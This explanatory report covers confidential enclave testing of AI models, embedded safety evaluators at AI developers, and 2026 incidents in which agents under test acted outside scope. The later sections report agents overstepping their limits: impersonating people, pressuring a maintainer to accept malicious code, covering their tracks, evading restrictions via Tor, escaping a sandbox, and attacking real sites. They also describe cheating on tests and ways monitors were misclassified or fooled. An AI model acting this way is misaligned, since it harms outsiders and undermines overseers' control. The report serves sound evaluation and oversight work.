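In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave test with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds from agreeing on the test to getting the result. Moving the data and running the model took only 71 seconds of that.

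OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot didn't protect anything confidential. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a second pilot that did. Outsiders tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The auditing institute AVERI used prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

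Staff at AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and graded them. Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, and the testers couldn't see the weights. But AVERI only sent prompts and read answers, which any API customer can do. It didn't examine activations or gradients. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a tester can hide its questions from a developer, but it doesn't show that an enclave can support deep study of a closed model's internals.

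Trask and colleagues report that even the secrecy had gaps. Some of the software that runs Gemini is proprietary, and removing it would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google was thus the developer, the owner of the machines and a participant in the checking. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. A tester that mainly wants to hide its questions from Google would be better protected on another company's cloud, with someone else checking the reports, but Google would then have to trust that company's machines with its weights.

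### What an enclave costs

Reports on both pilots give the loss of computing speed as less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 description of its H100 chip, not from the pilots. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the main slowdowns to encrypting data as it moves between the ordinary processor and the graphics processor (GPU), and to a short extra delay each time the GPU starts a new piece of work. Asking a model an ordinary set of questions moves little data between the two processors. Tests that copy activations out of the GPU for every token would move much more, so the 5% figure may be too low for the kind of testing that most needs an enclave.

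Larger models also need more hardware. The Gemini pilot used one GPU with 80 GB of memory, but a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 13 such GPUs for the weights alone. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that H100s encrypt neither their own memory nor the direct links between GPUs. A secure system of several H100s has to send traffic between them through the host processor instead, which is slower.

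NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips reduce this problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs as well, and protects the weights, prompts and activations throughout. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation passes. Trask and colleagues still list clusters of many machines as future work. The report on the 2024 pilot also warns that the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal secrets about the model.

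People's time may cost more than computing time. In the 2024 pilot, agreeing on and approving a trivial test took almost 27 minutes, even with everyone present. If a tester revised its code 50 times and each approval took that long, approvals alone would occupy staff on both sides for about 22 hours. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and hope that standard software will eventually make checking an enclave as easy as noticing the lock icon in a web browser. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

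### When the hardware fails

The chip's secret numbers are the most serious weak point. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker can extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone. The chip's attestation depends on this secret. An attacker who has it could sign a false report from an ordinary computer, and the developer's server would release the decryption key to that unprotected machine.

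Other attacks need physical access. In one called TEE.fail, researchers attached a probe to a computer's memory connections and recovered the key used to attest Intel's enclaves. Google's pilot relied on the same Intel technology and ran on machines Google owned. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with them, but a tester can't assume the hardware will always keep out the machine's owner.

GPUs have weaknesses of their own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that encryption makes it harder to reconstruct a model by eavesdropping on the traffic between a computer's components. But it lists research on attacking NVIDIA chips through electromagnetic signals, shared caches and injected code.

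The software around the hardware can fail too. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited an enclave system that WhatsApp built to process private messages with AI. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the system loaded settings after it measured the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the enclave run extra code, and the attestation would still have looked correct.

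*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws or hidden backdoors. The limits of attestation also affect a suggestion by Trask and colleagues for testing models that are good at hacking. They speculate that if such a model tried to alter its own sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But the scheme they describe measures software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator could change the code after the enclave has signed its hash. Detecting tampering by the model would require measuring the software repeatedly during the test.

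Users also have to trust the chip manufacturer. The lowest layers of its software are secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues respond that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to target one victim. This is less reassuring about the manufacturer. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a foreign government's institute that tests an American model this way relies on American companies to keep its questions secret.

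Because an enclave can be physically attacked, it matters who hosts it. If the tester hosts it, a successful attack could expose the weights, which the developer can't recall. An attack on an enclave hosted by the developer could instead expose the tester's questions, which would harm the tester, though the tester can write new ones. For the most capable models, it therefore makes sense to keep the machines with the developer, or with a cloud company that both sides trust, even though this protects the tester less.

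### Experiments that don't fit in a sealed box

Testers often don't know which experiment will be useful. They try a prompt, notice something odd in the answer and change the next test. An enclave that runs only code both sides have approved makes this slow. OpenMined's software lets each side supply a mock version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code without seeing the real one. This catches programming errors, but a mock model doesn't produce the odd answers that would make testers change their plans.

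Agents are also difficult to test in an enclave, because an agent that has to browse the web or attack a practice network needs somewhere to act. The tester can put a small imitation network inside the enclave, but each connection to the outside makes the enclave less sealed. A developer may still prefer the enclave to a sandbox it can't inspect, because both sides can check the enclave's network rules before the agent starts.

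A sealed test also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. If a tester runs a helpful-only version in an enclave and receives all the replies itself, the developer has no log that would show someone on the tester's team asking for help with a real weapon. The two sides could move the software for trigger-based disclosure into the enclave and have it send out only an alarm, without the conversation.

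The developer may also find it harder to dispute a bad result, because it can't look up the questions and a tester that wants to reuse them won't publish them. Attestation helps a little. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, proposes a "verifiable clean room" in which both sides get cryptographic proof of exactly what ran. A tester could use this proof to show that a score came from the agreed program and wasn't edited afterwards. People would still have to judge whether the questions were good, and an independent reviewer could do so under a confidentiality agreement.

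Enclaves currently work best for fixed sets of secret questions, because the code changes little and the output is small. A remote environment run by the developer is more practical for exploring a model's internals. The analysis runs next to the weights, with a strict cap on how much data can leave. The tester has to accept that the developer could watch, but it can run its most sensitive questions in a separate enclave session.

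## Testers who work inside the developer

Even a tester with a remote login sees only what the developer has set up for the test. An embedded evaluator moves in with the developer instead, usually in its offices, and studies the model where staff train it and put it to work. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that such an evaluator should see about as much as the developer's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers. (Charnock also led the January paper on access levels.)

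### Why tests of the finished model can come too late

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is too late for some dangers. Developers use their newest models internally, often long before customers can. During that time, a misaligned model could run copies of itself out of the developer's sight or tamper with its successor's training.

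Apollo Research's main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a sandbox during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No test of the finished version could have prevented that. A tester who only uses the model through an API also can't learn whether the company's monitoring covers every internal agent, or whether anyone responds when it raises an alarm.

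In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had already given another reason, which concerns scheming. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to act and its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow. Suppose a half-trained model writes in its reasoning that it is pleasing the grader to protect its own goals. The developer notices and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and the remarks stop. The model may have lost those goals, or it may only have stopped writing about them. A tester who gets only the finished model can't tell which, but a tester who also has the earlier snapshots and a record of the fix at least knows what to look for.

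Developers make many such fixes during a training run. Each may be sensible, but Apollo Research warns that a long series of them becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to make its reasoning look good. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine snapshots of the model, the training data and a log of the developer's decisions. This work can run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release the way a last-minute test does.

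Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, and admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a model of this kind emerge outside experiments. The Hugging Face break-in exposed weak containment and monitoring, so it doesn't settle the question either. It does support the simpler point about timing, which holds whether or not models ever scheme.

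### METR's first two stays

METR tried this approach in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, so that the monitor would be much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a tester with only an API key would have had almost no chance of finding it.

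Working on site doesn't guarantee testers deep access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had shortcomings. But they couldn't query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

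### Anthropic and METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and described an ongoing arrangement. On 16 October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would have employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

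"Employee-level" is a loose term, since a recruiter and a senior researcher don't see the same systems. It also doesn't specify whose computers METR uses, what METR may publish or who can end the arrangement. Charnock and colleagues would make the term more precise by comparing the evaluator's access with that of particular staff. They also want the developer to grant every further request unless it has a specific reason not to, and to share that reason with the evaluator. If the arrangement really is ongoing, METR will be able to check later whether Anthropic's fixes work, which is hard to do in three weeks.

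In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Access alone won't create it, because Anthropic invited METR, and a company can withdraw a commitment it made unilaterally. For stronger oversight, somebody other than Anthropic would have to decide when the reviews end and have the power to act on the findings. Charnock and colleagues suggest sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that failed, the evaluator would go to a government agency.

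### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic on 12 September with a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations. The programme's protocol provides for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises.

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week stay, starting in early December. Transluce staff will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier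 runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe enough.

OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks, but doesn't pay Transluce for the work. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the stay, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

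Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer stay at OpenAI, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. According to OpenAI's description of the first stage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team can use selected models and training snapshots, relevant training data, records of OpenAI's interventions during training, and the monitoring systems along with the behaviour they flagged. It can also talk to researchers who know the background. As described, this access covers all three kinds of material that Apollo Research had asked for in July.

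METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. METR can query snapshots from the run, read records of the model's attempts and of the monitoring, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed to do this again.

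Goodfire, which specialises in the inner workings of models, will instead help to monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI.

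The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce fall short of what Charnock and colleagues recommend:

| | Recommended by Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Access | Equal to that of staff who assess similar risks | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
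| Public reports | Detailed, at least every quarter | Two | One, on released models only |
| Redactions | Sensitive material only; the evaluator indicates whether they affect the conclusions | Confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce may disclose a meaningful effect on its conclusions |

Transluce's published terms contain no rule about ending the pilot early. In practice, OpenAI could end it within minutes, because it owns the devices, the network and the workspace.

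### Altman's pledge and what followed

Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to that. Its statement is strong evidence because Transluce knows the terms it signed and has good reason to maintain its relationship with OpenAI.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the four have very narrow access and that only two of them really seem able to talk to employees. None can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve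 OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because it is voluntary and the partners are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as honouring a different promise, made under the White House Accord, and didn't mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, but hopes the pilot will lead to something better.

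OpenAI pointed out in its reply to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance for its most advanced models, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

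Both accounts can be true, because Ahmad is defending the depth of the access while the critics object to its breadth. The depth is considerable. If all six of Apollo Research's team work full time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's stay at Anthropic. But the pledge was meant to provide breadth. An employee who hears a rumour can look through another team's documents, while an assessor with a fixed scope mostly finds answers to questions that somebody thought of beforehand. Apollo Research wrote in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, so the pilot also falls short of Apollo Research's own standard.

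### What the developer keeps and what it can't take back

Few arrangements give a developer more control over the model itself than embedding testers. The model stays on the developer's systems, the tester doesn't need a key that works over the internet, and staff can stop an experiment at once. When the stay ends, the tester has no copy to delete, and the developer can close the tester's account.

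Tests of the monitoring are a partial exception. A tester who learns how to hide an agent from the monitor could use that method until the developer fixes the flaw. The developer therefore needs a second safeguard during these tests, such as a network with no outside connection.

More importantly, the tester becomes an insider. Limits on outgoing data can protect training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, but as Apollo Research points out, they can't stop a tester from remembering a detail of the training method. The usual protection for such secrets is a confidentiality agreement. A tester may also accidentally see secrets on a screen or overhear them in a conversation in the next room.

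Charnock and colleagues draw on other industries for ways to reduce this risk. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its team works in a lockable office and has read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, the other side's experts may have to read source code on a secured computer without removing any copies. An AI developer could likewise keep evaluators away from unrelated teams and screen any notes they take out.

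Another protection is a cooling-off period, during which the evaluator may not work for a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. Employees of AI developers may be able to move directly to a rival, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator under a strict cooling-off rule could in some respects be less of a risk than the developer's own staff. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

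A cooling-off period doesn't help when an evaluator works for two rivals at once. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn how each company trains and monitors its models. This is partly good for safety, because a flaw that METR finds at one company may also exist at the other. Apollo Research likewise hopes to spread its expertise across several developers. But the overlap also gives developers a reason to insist on separate teams, and if those teams can't talk to each other, METR loses much of the benefit of working with both companies.

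### Who controls the findings

A developer that hosts its evaluators also gains influence over what they find and what they can prove. OpenAI approves the evaluators, agrees on the scope, decides on requests for more access and sees the report before the public does. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings are published. That is reasonable for a flaw that an agent or an intruder could exploit, like the one METR found at Anthropic. But without a deadline, the developer could delay a report for months.

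The new terms improve on OpenAI's earlier ones in one respect. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it reviewed and approved its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI may request redactions. Disputes about redactions go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it the unredacted report.

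But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is awkward because the danger from internal models is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If the internal model turned out to be far more deceptive than the released ones, the committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. A less strict rule seems workable. METR published conclusions about agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It added that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions contained nothing else important to those conclusions.

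A separate rule covers conversations with staff. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information based on an employee's remarks unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is unrelated to hardware attestation. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a week in August. If Apollo Research can confirm this from the logs, it can report the gap, subject to any redactions. If it can't get the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the remark, Apollo Research may report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

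The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to correct. Its weakness is that the company holds the logs needed to confirm a remark and may not want to confirm it. The right to disclose a refusal therefore matters a great deal. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the pilot. They discourage OpenAI from refusing, but if it does refuse, readers still won't know what was withheld.

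Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts and report its progress. They also mention that exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before the findings are published, could encourage nervous companies to take part. Such a clause would undo most of the other protections, because the developer could use it after reading a damaging draft. If a contract has one, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the developer used it.

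Developers don't have complete control either. A court can demand an evaluator's records. A federal judge, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites no evaluators creates no such records, so under voluntary programmes only the companies that take part face this legal risk.

### The dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI may have made employees more cautious in autumn 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Press reports linked the dismissals to an allegation that they had shared confidential information with METR.

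Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. They say they followed the working norms of the time, under which OpenAI encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They also deny being the source of a press leak. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed.

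The allegation and the letter could both be accurate. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, a job that largely involves sharing non-public information with outsiders. Whether a particular disclosure broke the rules depends on what OpenAI had authorised, and according to the letter, employees can no longer tell. People also move between developers and outside testers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Informal trust between former colleagues speeds up safety work but also makes it easier to disclose too much.

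The approved list in Apollo Research's agreement gives the employees on it a clearer rule, because they know that they may talk. It helps less when an engineer who isn't on the list believes that a monitor is failing, because that engineer can't discuss the problem in any depth with Apollo Research's team unless the team first involves OpenAI.

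## Agents that acted outside the test while testers were running them

Approved lists and confidentiality agreements restrain the people who handle a lent model, but not the model itself. In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents, the agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Similar cases came to light that month in test environments built by the security company Irregular, and in October at another tester, Trajectory Labs.

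### The test at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test of hacking skills on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new range with an existing one. According to OpenAI (2026), each agent had to break into three connected environments and retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves the attack succeeded.

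AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems.

Most runs went as intended. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
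|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are a poor guide to how often these models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. Most of the 19 actions were part of a connected series by one Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that an agent running another developer's model had left in public. A different outcome in one early run might have changed several later ones.

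### What the agents did

The worst behaviour came from an agent that wanted an open-source project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted hidden instructions where other AI tools might follow them. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol took two less serious actions. It used real outside accounts and services to look for a way into the range, and it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. OpenAI reports that the setup didn't work.

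AISI found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, though some had limited effects in contained circumstances. The worst attempts failed largely because people were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded.

None of the agents broke out of the sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems as designed but did not protect anyone on the internet.

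### Why it happened

AISI believes the agents were trying to complete the task it had set, and that several of its own choices made their attempts dangerous. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. A nearly impossible task may make a model more likely to break rules. But some agents acted outside the test even with the correct instructions, so the misconfigured prompt explains only part of the behaviour.

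The prompt also gave no rules for using the internet, though it identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI hadn't thought it necessary to tell a model with alignment training not to deceive strangers. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it admits that it didn't reconsider that decision quickly enough as they improved.

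AISI had already seen signs that agents don't behave as testers intend. In April, it described an agent that worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organisation was running it and who one of the operators was. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber tests. Neither finding involved an attack on outsiders, but both were reasons to rely less on the agents' restraint.

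AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and can't yet say how likely they are elsewhere. It also can't be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. Its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which doesn't settle whether the agents knew this. Whether they knew makes no difference to a maintainer who receives malicious code, but it matters for prevention, because clearer instructions might stop an agent that doesn't realise its actions are real but not one that realises it and carries on.

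### Three days, one hour and six days

AISI's incident overlapped with the discovery of the others, so the dates are easier to follow together:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review old transcripts and stops its cyber tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents in Irregular's test environments |
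| 25 July | Unsanctioned activity begins at AISI |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 28 July | AISI detects the activity and stops its tests |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved too |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI about its incident |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts |

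The agents at AISI went unnoticed for up to about three days. AISI's general security monitoring caught them when it flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the open-source project. If it had used an ordinary connection, the monitoring might not have flagged it.

Within an hour of the alert, AISI staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The same day, AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. An instant response would have shortened the agents' three days of freedom by less than 2%, whereas detection within the first hour would have shortened them by about 97%.

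OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI contained it and one day before the public learned of it. AISI's report gives no date for telling Anthropic, whose model took 17 of the 19 actions.

The six days didn't prolong the incident, because AISI had already stopped the agents. But other testers may have been using the same models with the same filters off, and a developer can't warn them or suspend their access until it hears of the problem. Hurel and colleagues proposed a deadline, measured in hours, for reporting dangerous abilities, which would be just as useful for reporting dangerous actions.

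Anthropic was also slow to warn outside testers. When AISI's agents began to misbehave, Anthropic had already stopped its own cyber tests and found a case in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but mentions no warning to other testers before the paper was published on 30 July. An earlier warning might have persuaded AISI to keep Mythos 5 off the open internet.

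### Irregular's fictional company

Irregular builds simulated companies for AI models to attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one simulation that tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach a firm's sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the firm and believed no real organisation used it. But the name matched a real, little-known web domain, and the agents could reach it because a misconfiguration had given them internet access.

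Nearly all the agents attacked the simulated firm, as intended. But in four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching it and attacked the real site instead. It extracted passwords and keys, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI reports that one of its models similarly exploited a basic weakness in a real website.

Anthropic found two more cases in other simulations by Irregular. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

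In these tests, Anthropic's prompt said that the model had no internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied gave it access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. Trying to open one public website from inside the environment might have revealed the mistake.

The false statement also gave the agents a reason to treat every system they found as part of the exercise. Telling them the truth might have helped, but it wouldn't have been enough, since AISI's agents knew they had internet access and misused it anyway.

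OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment was closed except for a service that fetched software packages, and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service. AISI, by contrast, had left the internet open on purpose, and Irregular had done so by mistake, so their tests don't show whether a properly closed sandbox would have contained the models.

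### The set-up or the model

Irregular thinks the attack on the real domain reveals nothing particularly notable about any model. The site lacked common protections, most leading models could have exploited it, and better use of existing safeguards would prevent most such incidents. Anthropic at first took a similar view and called its three cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

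Anthropic (2026) later withdrew that judgement, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

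Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness. It also built a simulated challenge that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In September, however, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

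Out-Law mentions that some commentators suspected the developers of publicising their incidents to show off their models' power. That suspicion is hard to extend to AISI, because it is a government body that sells no models and had to pause some of its own work.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A tester can check isolation before the test starts, but can't check how the model will behave, because finding that out is often the purpose of the test.

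The instructions should still be as good as possible. An agent needs a task it can solve, a clear list of permitted targets and a way to give up. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI's website

In October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs probed for weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and impersonated the group's staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes the three events. The agents didn't access any private data.

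This incident caused only minor harm compared with the July cases, but by October AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI had all publicly described similar failures. It also happened during an alignment evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which looked at how a model tends to behave, whereas AISI and Irregular were measuring hacking skills.

Most of the new rules are about tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's requirements, for example, apply to partners that run pre-release models without cyber safeguards. They might not cover an alignment test of a released model with its filters on, even if the agent has a web browser and an email account. It would be better to base the rules on what the agent can reach, whatever the test is meant to measure.

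Impersonation is also harder to spot than a break-in. A message sent under a false name may contain no attack code, so a monitor needs information about who the agent is supposed to be.

### Finding a real attack among simulated ones

Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does in a hacking test, because the tools are designed to detect hacking. The real attacks happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular also had little time to look for them, because developers typically wanted results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours.

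Reading a random sample of transcripts works only when incidents are fairly common. Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have given a 4% chance of seeing a bad run. At AISI, where 10 of the 122 runs went wrong, reading 30 at random would have given about a 95% chance of seeing one. AISI could have caught its problem by having a few people read transcripts every evening, but Anthropic and Irregular needed software to find theirs.

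Testers can learn more from where an agent connects than from what it does there. On a closed range, every legitimate target has a known address, so software can raise an alarm when an agent contacts any other address, without judging whether the contact is malicious. That rule would have caught the attacks on the real domain that matched Irregular's fictional firm. It works less well when the test allows downloads, because a website that hosts useful tools may also have users the agent could deceive.

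The monitor then has to interpret the agent's actions, which is riskier. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. A monitor therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a record of the agent's network connections.

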